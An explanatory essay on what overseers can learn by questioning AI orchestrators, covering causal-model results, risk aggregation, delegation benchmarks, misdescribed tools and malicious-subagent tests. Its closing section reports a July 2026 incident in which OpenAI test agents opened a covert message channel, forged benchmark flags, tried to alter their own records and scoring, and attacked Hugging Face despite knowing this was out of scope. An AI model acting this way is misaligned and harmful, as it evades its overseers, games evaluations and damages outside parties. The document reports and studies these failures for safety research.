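With many such changes, Richens and Everitt can recover the causal graph and its probabilities, exactly if the agent always chooses optimally and approximately if it falls slightly short. But they recover only the ancestors of the utility, the variables with a causal path to the agent's score, so *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the result as a model of the "utility-relevant environment". Whether the guard scratches a neighbour's car has no effect on the bet, so the agent has no reason to change its bet when the experimenter changes the number of scratched cars, and it may know nothing about them. The solvent in the river is outside the competitor's model for the same reason.

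The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Betting on the diamond satisfies this assumption because a bet does not move the diamond, but hiring a guard violates it because the hire affects who will be in the room. Delegation always works through someone else's actions, so the theorem does not cover it. Friedl and colleagues accept the same restriction for their results about when capable agents are truthful, and point to later work that partly removes it. Their definition of an honest answer does not depend on this restriction.

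Treating the guard as a chance variable also leaves out his aims and beliefs. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) give each agent its own decisions and utilities, but they assume that the agents correctly understand the situation and each other. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption, so an agent can be wrong about what another agent believes. In the paper's example, a person tests whether an AI reports its capabilities truthfully, and can see those capabilities directly. The AI wrongly thinks that the person is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only what it reports. It therefore hides its capabilities when they are high, and the person refuses to deploy it.

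Predicting this result requires knowing what the AI believes about the person. The SmartVault AI might likewise know the guard's pay, debts and record, but wrongly think he believes the camera can detect a fake. It would then expect him to be too afraid to steal. Friedl and colleagues suggest extending their work to cases where agents have different models of the world, but their current definition includes only one agent's beliefs.

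### The guard at three levels of prediction

How useful an honest answer about the guard is depends on how much the predictor represents about him. At the most detailed level, it simulates him. Suppose it can read his private messages, which it could not do in the original story, and the simulated guard orders a glass copy and makes the swap. The honest answer to "Will the diamond be there in the morning?" is then "no", and the owners can reject this guard and ask about another. If the predictor can rerun the simulation under different conditions, they can also ask whether he would still steal the diamond if somebody inspected it at midnight. But the reporter has to be able to read the simulation, which may be difficult if the simulation is an inner model with its own code.

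A predictor with less information may have only the record of such firms, in which 98 out of 100 contracts ended well. An honest reporter would then answer "yes, it will be there", or 98% if it gives probabilities. As in the original story, neither answer helps the owners decide which guard to reject. The owners can still use the probability to compare firms, to decide whether an inspection is worth paying for, or to judge that a 2% risk is too great for this diamond. They should also ask how the 98 successes were established, because a firm whose guards replace diamonds with perfect fakes will have an excellent record until somebody examines the stones.

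At the lowest level, the predictor represents nothing about the guard. It predicts another quiet night from camera footage of thousands of them. Its honest answer about the diamond is again "yes", perhaps with more confidence than before. If the owners ask whether the guard is a thief, the definition gives no honest answer, because the predictor's model has no variable for the guard. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the world, and acknowledge that it is unclear what honesty would mean without that assumption. The most useful reply would be that the forecast does not take the guard into account. The owners would then know they had to investigate him themselves.

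A reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" gives the same answer about the diamond whether the predictor has the firm's record or no information about the guard. The owners could tell these cases apart by adding a false entry to the record, showing that half the firm's contracts had ended in theft, and checking whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, they should not treat "yes" as evidence about the guard. This test can show only whether the predictor uses a piece of information, not whether it uses it well.

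### Forty small risks

An honest answer can also hide a risk that the model knows exactly. As an illustration, suppose that a model plans to delegate 40 tasks, and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious harm. If an overseer asks about any one task, the honest answer is that it will probably be safe. But the chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. An overseer who approves the tasks one by one will receive 40 honest assurances and will more likely than not have approved a harm.

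The overseer learns something different by asking about the whole plan. If asked "Will at least one task cause harm?", an honest model answers "yes", because the chance is 55%. It answers "none" when asked "How many tasks will cause harm?", because zero is the most probable number, at about 45%, compared with 36% for exactly one and 14% for exactly two. The two answers seem to contradict each other, although the model is honestly reporting the same beliefs both times.

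Best guesses can also change abruptly when the risk has hardly changed. Going from 34 tasks to 35 raises the chance of at least one harm from 49.7% to 50.7%, which changes the honest answer from "no" to "yes".

Friedl and colleagues recognise that someone asking an agent about an uncertain quantity may want to know whether it firmly believes one value, how probable it thinks a value is, what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. They choose the best guess because it is conceptually simpler and because language models usually make plain assertions. An overseer deciding whether to approve 40 delegations would find the probability of 55% and the average of 0.8 harms much more useful than a best guess.

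Developers can reward a model for reporting probabilities with a scoring rule. If the model reports a probability r, it might receive a penalty of (1 − r)² when the harm happens and r² when it does not. For a true risk p, the average penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is lowest when r = p. A model that believes the risk is 2% therefore does better by reporting 2% than by reporting zero. But the developers must find out whether the harm happened in order to apply the penalty, and they would score a perfect fake as a success.

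Knowing the correct probability of harm for each task is not enough to calculate the risk of the whole plan, because the risks may not be independent. Forty guards from the same firm may have the same corrupt manager. In every row of the table below, each task has a 2% chance of causing harm and the average number of harms is 0.8.

| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one harm | Honest answer to "Will any task cause harm?" | Risk of another task if one has caused harm |
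|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55% | Yes | 2% |
| A one-in-ten chance that conditions are bad for all tasks, with a risk of 11% each in bad conditions and 1% otherwise | 40% | No | 6.5% |
| Either all the tasks cause harm or none does | 2% | No | 100% |
| At most one task can cause harm | 80% | Yes | 0% |

An overseer who knows only that each of the 40 tasks has a 2% risk of causing harm can therefore conclude only that the chance of at least one harm is between 2% and 80%. A low figure is not necessarily reassuring. If the tasks either all cause harm or none do, the chance is 2% and "no" is the honest answer to whether any will cause harm, but the overseer is accepting a 2% chance of 40 harms at once.

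The overseer could find this out by asking how likely the other tasks are to cause harm if one does. If the risks have a common cause, the overseer could also let the model delegate a few tasks, inspect the results, and approve the rest only if those results were safe. This would help little if the risks were independent, and it would fail if the inspection could not detect the harm.

The model must also account for how the risks are related. If it gives the 40 tasks to copies of one subagent, they may all misread an instruction in the same way. A model that treated their errors as independent could report in good faith a 55% chance that at least one task causes harm, when the true figure was close to 2%. It could also fail to warn that all 40 might cause harm together.

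## Orchestrators that see only what their subagents and tools report

In the examples so far, a delegator lacked information because a guard concealed it or because training gave the delegator no reason to learn it. In current AI systems, a delegator can also lack information simply because of how developers design the system. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It usually receives only a short answer from each subagent, and its information about its tools comes mainly from their descriptions.

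### Why the orchestrator does not see the work

A language model works from its context, the text it can read at a given moment. The context has a limited size, and models tend to use it less well as it fills up. A model that has read fifty web pages to answer one question may therefore handle the next question worse. Delegation avoids this by having another model instance read the pages.

In *SemaClaw*, a paper on an open-source framework for personal AI agents, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement. The orchestrator writes out a subtask in ordinary language, and the subagent carries it out in a separate context with its own instructions and tools. The orchestrator receives the result without the reasoning behind it, so its context does not grow in proportion to the work. Zhu and colleagues count this as a benefit, but they also see a risk in using ordinary language.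 No formal contract fixes what the subagent must do, so the result depends heavily on how well the orchestrator phrases the request.

*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) presents a framework for scientific computing in which a subagent is another tool that the orchestrator can call. In one example, a subagent explores the folders containing a scientific paper's source files, reads whatever looks relevant and returns only the essential information. Subagents can call further subagents, so a delegation chain can be any length. In a planned extension, an agent would not know whether another agent or a person had called it. Delegation chains can also form without being planned. During an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned work to each other without permission.

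The subagent decides what is essential enough to report. Suppose an orchestrator asks for the results table from a paper, and a subagent two levels down deletes some old files to make room for the unpacked source. The table is correct, and a report limited to essential information does not mention the deletion. If overseers then ask the orchestrator whether the task destroyed any data, its honest answer is "no", even though the subagent deleted files.

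Information can also get lost before or after it reaches an orchestrator. Orchestral can cut a tool's output to a fixed length, or replace it with another model's summary, before the orchestrator reads it. Many systems also compress an orchestrator's history when its context fills up. Zhu and colleagues warn that the summary may omit a constraint the user stated early on, or misreport how a subtask ended. The model gets no sign of the error, builds on it and cannot recover the original text. It may therefore be unable to report a problem that it could have reported earlier.

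The people who run the system may be able to find information in it that the orchestrator never had. Orchestral, for example, can save conversations to files. But Zhu and colleagues point out that when a task fails, someone has to reconstruct the full reasoning to tell whether the fault lay in the orchestrator's plan, a subagent's work or the handover between them.

Several studies have measured what goes wrong when an orchestrator sees only what its subagents and tools report. They record what orchestrators received and what they did next, but none examines an orchestrator's internal state, so the orchestrators may have inferred more than they were told. Most of the studies count wrong answers and failed tasks rather than harms.

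### A blocked website that the subagent did not mention

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested delegation on questions that are easy to divide. Each question required several independent facts, such as the publication years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prizes, GDP growth in four countries, or the launch years of four products. One part of each dataset covered facts from 2021 or earlier, which the models might have learned in training. The other covered facts from 2025 or 2026, which became available only after the models' training data ended.

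The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, all from 2025. Each model answered in four setups: from memory, with its own web search, as an orchestrator that had to delegate every fact, and as an orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate. The orchestrators had no direct web access. Their subagents were fresh instances of the same model with a search tool, and sent back only a final answer. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and datasets.

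| Set-up | Older facts | Facts from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| One model with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator, delegation optional | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator, delegation required | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but reduced it by about ten percentage points on new ones. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, required delegation was less accurate than a single model in 21 and more accurate in 10. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures fell from 89% on its own to 35% when it had to delegate. Qwen was more accurate when it had to delegate in six of its eight conditions.

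On one of the GDP questions, the orchestrator told a subagent to find a figure on the World Bank's website, but the site's policy on automated visitors kept the subagent from opening the page. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same obstacle. Overseers could not have learned about the problem by asking the orchestrator, because only the subagent had that information.

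Websites blocked access in 13% of attempts when one model worked alone, 17% when delegation was required and 20% when it was optional. On questions where this happened, single models got about 73% right, compared with 54% under required delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single model sees the error message and can try another source. But blocked pages did not occur on exactly the same questions in each set-up, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the lower accuracy. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the loss of error messages may contribute to it.

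The orchestrators may have suspected that something was wrong. In up to 54% of cases on older GDP figures, GPT-5 sent out the same task again immediately after receiving an answer. This could be doubt or just habit, since orchestrators also repeated between 6% and 9% of the tasks that subagents had answered correctly. An overseer with access to the model's latent knowledge could have checked whether the model doubted the answers.

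An obvious remedy is to tell subagents to report the pages they could not open. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this on the recent GDP questions. GPT-5's score rose from 43% to 51% with optional delegation and from 35% to 44% with required delegation, in each case closing about a sixth of the gap to its score as a single model. gpt-oss-120b's scores fell from 70% to 62% and from 73% to 64%, respectively. Each score comes from only 30 prompts, and three of the four new scores lie within the 95% confidence interval of the old one, so the instruction may have had little effect either way. Some proposals would instead require the delegator to find out and report what its delegates did. Passing every subagent's full record to the orchestrator could restore the missing information, but Stojanovska and colleagues note that this would undermine the context savings from delegation.

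Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna with three existing methods for dividing work among subagents. Two of their benchmarks, command-line tasks and writing a whole code repository from one specification, consist of closely connected steps. On these, all 12 combinations of method, model and benchmark scored below the same model working alone. On the other two, which cover research reports and everyday assignments, nine of the 12 scored higher than the model alone.

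Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each step depends on earlier ones. If two parts of a task share only one piece of information, a subagent can pass it on in a short answer. If later steps need many details from earlier work, a short answer is likely to leave some out. When a subagent writes its answer, it is hard to predict whether anyone will later need to know about a harmful side effect, but the benchmark scores do not show whether such side effects occurred.

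Even when the answers contain enough information, the orchestrator has to put them together. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators that had no tools of their own and could not see part of the task. A language model graded how well they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results, and they scored lowest overall on combining the results. An orchestrator may therefore have every piece of a warning in its context without working out what the pieces imply. By the criteria in ARC's 2021 report, reading the pieces would not be enough for it to know about the danger.

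### A mistake divided between two models

The orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* also misinformed their subagents without knowing it. When they passed on a book title, they often added details that the user had not given, such as an author or whether the work was a book or a film. Such details can help a subagent find an obscure work. But when GPT-5 delegated questions about books from 2026, only 4% to 6% of what it added about the type of work was correct. In one case, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a new book by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked a subagent about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the book.

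In another case, the title was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 told the subagent to look for a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted this as its final answer. The orchestrator could have checked the user's original request and seen that it had added "film" itself, but it did not know that the search had found a novel. The subagent did not know that the user had never mentioned a film.

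This is a small example of jointly held knowledge, because the two contexts together contained enough to expose the mistake but neither was sufficient alone. If overseers asked the orchestrator whether 1913 was correct, it could sincerely answer that it probably was. They would do better to ask which parts of its instructions to the subagent came from the user, because the orchestrator has that information. The answer would reveal the unsupported assumption, though not the right date.

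Orchestrators sometimes receive the right answer and reject it. In one case, a subagent running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the year at 2022 and judged the subagent wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers in this way. They caution against telling orchestrators to accept every answer, because subagents make mistakes.

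### How often agents withhold or ignore information

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven frameworks in which several language models work together, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Many later studies use this classification. The types include an agent withholding relevant information and an agent ignoring what another agent has told it. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* retells an example of withholding, in which an agent knew the format required for a login and did not tell another agent.

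Withheld information appears to account for 0.8% of the failures and ignored information for 1.9%, or 2.7% together. These shares come from a list that is almost certainly the work of Cemri and colleagues, although *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents them as rates in its own experiments. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports the same 15.7% for repeated steps and 13.2% for actions that contradict an agent's reasoning as results from Cemri and colleagues. Meiklejohn also gives 12.4% for agents that fail to recognise when to stop, which is exactly the amount needed to bring the other shares to 100%.

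The paper's figures have changed between revisions. For example, Gradient Flow gives 13.6% for incorrect checking, whereas the list gives 9.1%. For a similar reason, *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on handovers between agents, leaves out the shares of individual types.

A share of 2.7% probably understates how often missing information matters. The classification counts related failures separately. Agents that do not ask for clarification make up another 6.8%, and missing or incorrect checks make up 17.3%. Someone reading the record of a run can also identify withholding only if the record shows that an agent had the information. The models that Cemri and colleagues studied were also old, and included GPT-4 and Claude 3.

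The systems Cemri and colleagues studied also differed from those in which each agent has a private context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that they based their classification on agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with private contexts cannot lose a shared conversation history, but they can fail in other ways, such as delegating a task and not using the result. Withholding information may also not be a failure when agents work for different people or companies, because an agent may have good reason to keep its client's information private.

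Withholding can be much more common in other settings. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same judging instructions to conversations between small models, on tests that include some where each agent is given private facts. The judge found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training meant to make the models share useful information, and in 18.7% after. These percentages are not comparable with the 0.8%, because they are shares of all conversations and a conversation can have several failures.

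The classification puts withholding a warning and ignoring one in the same broad group, but they have to be investigated differently. Questioning the orchestrator may be enough to reveal that it ignored a warning, but it will not reveal a warning that a subagent withheld.

### When a label decides whose answer counts

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied both situations and measured harm. In one of their tasks, a user wants to free some disk space, and the installed cleaning program deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator has four subagents, one of which has private instructions to ignore the risk, follow a harmful plan or seek control of the work, while the other three serve the user. The benchmark, TrustFork, contains 1,890 tasks.

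Mao and colleagues ran eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in up to three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. Each orchestrator saw a description of every subagent and the responses the harness passed back. It could not see the private instructions or check which model was really behind a description. It also could not change any files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised.

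The descriptions could include each subagent's model name, whether the model was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator. In some tasks, this information was false. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. False tier labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator called the risky subagent first, from 12.3% to 33.9%, and swapping the model names raised it from 21.9% to 33.5%.

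The effect on the final action was smaller. The risky response determined the action in 25.3% of tasks with reversed family labels and 18.1% with true labels. Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the labels, because a task can change a label without changing the model behind it. But in the examples they describe in detail, the set of models changes along with the label. If this is also true of the overall comparisons, part of the difference may come from the models.

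In one run of the disk-space task, false labels presented an outside subagent as a member of the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator let that subagent run the cleaning program, while the actual family member only inspected the script. Another subagent verified the work only after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success. Even an honest orchestrator could not have told its overseers that the label was false.

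In other runs, another subagent's response contradicted the risky one. Orchestrators still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. This warning was already in the orchestrator's context, so an overseer could have learned of it before the action by asking whether any subagent had disagreed. Asking only whether the plan was safe might have failed, because an orchestrator that had read the warning and dismissed it could sincerely answer "yes".

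More often, orchestrators received no such warning. When they were free to choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. When they had to consult all four, the figure was still 48.8%. Without contradicting evidence, they never reassigned the work. In some of these tasks, another subagent may have noticed the danger without reporting it, and in others perhaps none did. A subagent instructed to ignore risks may not have considered the danger either, so even the one that caused the harm may have had nothing to report.

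The harness also affected what orchestrators could know. A safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under the OpenCode harness and 51.3% under Pi, but in only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. Two systems built on the same model may answer an overseer's questions very differently because their harnesses deliver different amounts of information.

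The timing of a warning also mattered. When orchestrators consulted all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of the tasks they corrected before the first action and 56.5% of those they corrected afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Mao and colleagues tested some defences with one of the models, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the identity labels improved 20 of 24 results across the three harnesses, although the final harm score got slightly worse in two of them. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more persuasive. Correctly identifying a subagent's model does not reveal what instructions that model has received.

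A language model judged the outcomes, so the percentages are approximate. On 96 runs that experts also labelled, its agreement with them on final harm was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An orchestrator could also score well on final harm while handling warnings badly. Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final harm under OpenCode, but acted on the risky response in 92.0% of the cases where another subagent contradicted that response.

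### Tools that do not match their descriptions

A subagent can explain what it did if asked, but most tools are ordinary programs that can't, and a model often has only a written description to go on. Many models reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to any compatible AI system. The server provides each tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language. The model uses this information to choose a tool and cannot inspect the code while planning.

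Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers with the code that runs when a model calls them. The two did not match for 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900. Write Φ for what a tool is for and Ψ for the effects it has on its surroundings. Shi and colleagues count a tool as misdescribed if

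Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

where "claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The first condition covers a tool that does a different job from the one described, or more or less of it. The second covers a tool whose code has an effect that the description leaves out. A tool that has fewer effects than its description mentions does not meet the second condition.

Their main example is a tool described as looking up the weather. It also stores the city's name in a local history, updates a profile of the user and sends the query to an analytics service. The developer may consider this harmless, perhaps a way to make better recommendations later. But a model that reads the description will assume the tool only looks up the weather. If the user asks whether anyone is keeping a record of the cities she looks up, the model can honestly answer that it knows of no such record.

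Other mismatches would be more serious. Shi and colleagues imagine several tools that all claim to search local files by name. One tool's code deletes the file, another's gives every user of the computer access to the search folder, and a third's sends the search terms to a remote server. A model that called the second or third tool would get the search results it expected and have no reason to suspect that the tool had done anything else.

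The 9.93% figure does not estimate how many tools are dangerous, because the most frequent problem was a description that promised more than the code could do, which is more likely to make a task fail than to cause a hidden harm. The study also does not measure how often models call the misdescribed tools or how much damage results. A language model compared the descriptions with the code. Such models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, so Shi and colleagues asked it in one prompt whether the description and code were consistent and in another whether they were inconsistent, then settled any disagreement in a further step.

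As with the 40 delegated tasks, the small risk from each tool adds up. Ten tools chosen at random from this collection would include at least one misdescribed tool about 65% of the time. But a small fraction of servers provides most of the misdescribed tools, so an orchestrator that takes all its tools from a few servers may get many of them or none.

Whether anyone knows that a tool is misdescribed depends on how the mismatch arose. If a developer wrote a misleading description on purpose, the developer knows about the mismatch but the model has not been told. But Shi and colleagues do not assume bad intent. A programmer may add a feature and forget to update the description, or document a tool's effects carelessly from the start. After a few years, perhaps nobody remembers what the tool does besides its main job. Questioning the orchestrator, the subagents and the developers would then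 not reveal those other effects, even if they all answered honestly.

An inspector can still find the missing fact in the tool's code before any model calls the tool. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries that distribute MCP tools compare each tool's description with its code before listing it. This check would have caught the weather tool's report to the analytics service. It could not show what the service does with the report, because that code runs on someone else's computers.

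## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

Developers designed the delegation in the systems described so far. In July 2026, AI agents set up their own delegation during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Hundreds of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21.

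In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and thought from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the same day, August 26. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

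### How the agents found each other

The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives each agent a piece of software and a description of one vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability to break into the software and retrieve a string of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, although the benchmark's developers did not intend this.

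Starting July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own closed environment. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, which it calls the highly-persistent internal model (HPIM). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual filters against cyberattacks switched off for the test.

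The closed environments shared a store from which agents could download software packages. Agents with impossible tasks searched it for ways to cheat, saw traces of other agents' downloads and discovered that they could leave messages there. On the evening of July 8, one of them posted a request for ideas about its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

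The agent that started this message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It apparently believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not fully understand that its own message had inspired them. If an overseer had questioned it that night, it could honestly have denied drawing other agents into communicating, but it could not honestly have denied that agents were communicating.

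Agents used the package store to leave each other messages in June, and one gained administrator access to it. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused a number of tests, switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6 and allowed the tests to restart the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

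### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of its run, and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have received a perfect score just by submitting the flag.

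Agents that had seen their flag too early described themselves as "poisoned", because they thought the transcript would reveal it. To get past the imagined scorer, they tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, or interfere with the scoring. These attempts accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

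The attack grew out of the same projects. Agents targeted Hugging Face's systems to look for the scorer's code, or for records of earlier runs that showed how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

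Suppose the overseers had a reporter that translated an agent's beliefs perfectly, and they asked it why the agent was trying to alter its records. The reporter would have answered that the scorer was going to read them. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, this answer would have been honest but not truthful, because it matched the agent's belief but the belief was false. An overseer who knew nothing about the scoring would have accepted it as fact.

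Unlike the owners in the hired guard story, the people who ran this test could have known the missing fact. They could have recognised the mistake, which would have explained why the agents were behaving so strangely. Correcting it might have removed much of the reason for attacking Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the cheating, since the agents would then have known that they could just submit the flags.

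In its notes to a successor, PHASEONE10841 described the scorer as strict about how an agent had obtained its flag, and the successor planned its work accordingly. Asking more agents would not have exposed the error, because hundreds could have confirmed the claim in good faith while relying on the same reading of the same paper. Agents could not easily test the claim, because each one stopped running once it had submitted its answer and never learned its score.

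### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The successor arrived about ten hours after the board's first message. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It called itself PHASEONE[big]. The bracketed word replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. After reading its predecessor's notes, it reasoned that the agents could form a broad coalition but were duplicating too much work, and it began giving them assignments.

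PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments over the next few days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, during the periods when it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators became busier. The estimates are uncertain because they compare counts that used different methods of identifying an assignment.

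The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agent runs at random, and nine had received an assignment from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. If the sample is representative of the 1,200 agents on the board, the coordinator's assignments reached about 200 to 575 of them.

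In one of these chains, PHASEONE[big] used recruiters to try to find out how the scorer worked. The best way was for an agent to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board and then submit its answer, but this could ruin the agent's own result. PHASEONE[big] therefore put a series of agents in charge of the project and told them to find others whose budgets had almost run out. After many failed attempts, one volunteer's experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The volunteer had already submitted its answer by then, so nobody could ask it what else it had noticed.

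Some volunteers were reluctant. One agent pressed another to keep its promise, arguing that the other agent was already poisoned and would lose nothing, while the result would save hundreds. This argument assumed a check that did not exist. A poisoned agent could still have submitted its flag and passed, so it did have something to lose, but neither the agent that made the request nor the one that accepted it knew this. OpenAI would have had no reason to regret a failed attempt to cheat, but the same mistake could lead an agent to sacrifice legitimate work on another agent's honest advice.

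PHASEONE[big] was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The search for a way in seems to have begun on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there and asked the board for credentials. On the morning of July 10, another agent found working credentials and posted them. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents had abandoned other projects to join. Several new coordinators then assigned them to different parts of the attack.

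Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon took part in the attack. Only 25 of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators had classified were acting on a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour. An overseer who had questioned PHASEONE[big] about every assignment it gave would therefore have missed much of the attack. When PHASEONE10841 asked for credentials two days earlier, there was probably no plan for an intrusion on this scale for any agent to report.

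### What the coordinator could see of the work further down

PHASEONE[big] could see more of its delegates' work than the orchestrators in the experiments could see of theirs. Its delegates worked on an open board, so it could read their exchanges with the agents they had recruited as well as their reports to it. But it probably followed only a fraction of the messages, which were so compressed that the investigators struggled to understand them without knowing what the sender had been doing.

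The transcripts show that the coordinator, PHASEONE[big], made some effort to stay informed. It read reports of early experiments on the scorer before putting anyone in charge of new ones, and asked two agents to audit one of its own reports. In one assignment during the attack, it asked for negative results as well as positive ones. It also hoped, though it thought this unlikely, that Hugging Face's systems were supplying the programs the agents had to break into, and it sent agents to look for a connection. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest.

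The coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards. Wijk and colleagues could not establish whether it had lost interest, run out of budget, finished its task or stopped for some other reason. They also do not establish how much it knew about work two or more steps down the chain, or about how far other agents had got into Hugging Face's systems. They do not report whether it thought the attack was permissible. Their general findings on that question come from searches of 10 to 30 transcripts, and they do not say whether the coordinator's was among them.

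Someone with access to the transcripts could probably find out more, because the investigators matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators could not question HPIM itself, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. If PHASEONE[big] was an instance of HPIM, as nearly all the agents were, researchers would now need OpenAI to restore that access before they could use even a complete solution to ELK on it.

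For other agents, the record does show gaps between what a delegator wanted and what it knew had happened:

- One agent urged another to try to force a restart of its own environment. The second agreed and promised to report back. It never did, and over the next ten minutes the others concluded from its silence that it had permanently stopped.
- Another agent had told its colleagues to leave some shared files alone, then discovered that one of them had changed the files. A job it had scheduled would now have run something it did not intend. Before that discovery, it would have honestly described the wrong job to an overseer.
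- Restarts could return an agent to an earlier state of memory while leaving its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending. Its honest account of its own actions would have left them out.

Recipients could not always be sure who was giving them instructions, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody had wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for checking the signatures, and they signed 429 messages by the end of that day. But at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

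### What the participants knew

In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues searched, agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something their task did not allow. They saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that its user had authorised work only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

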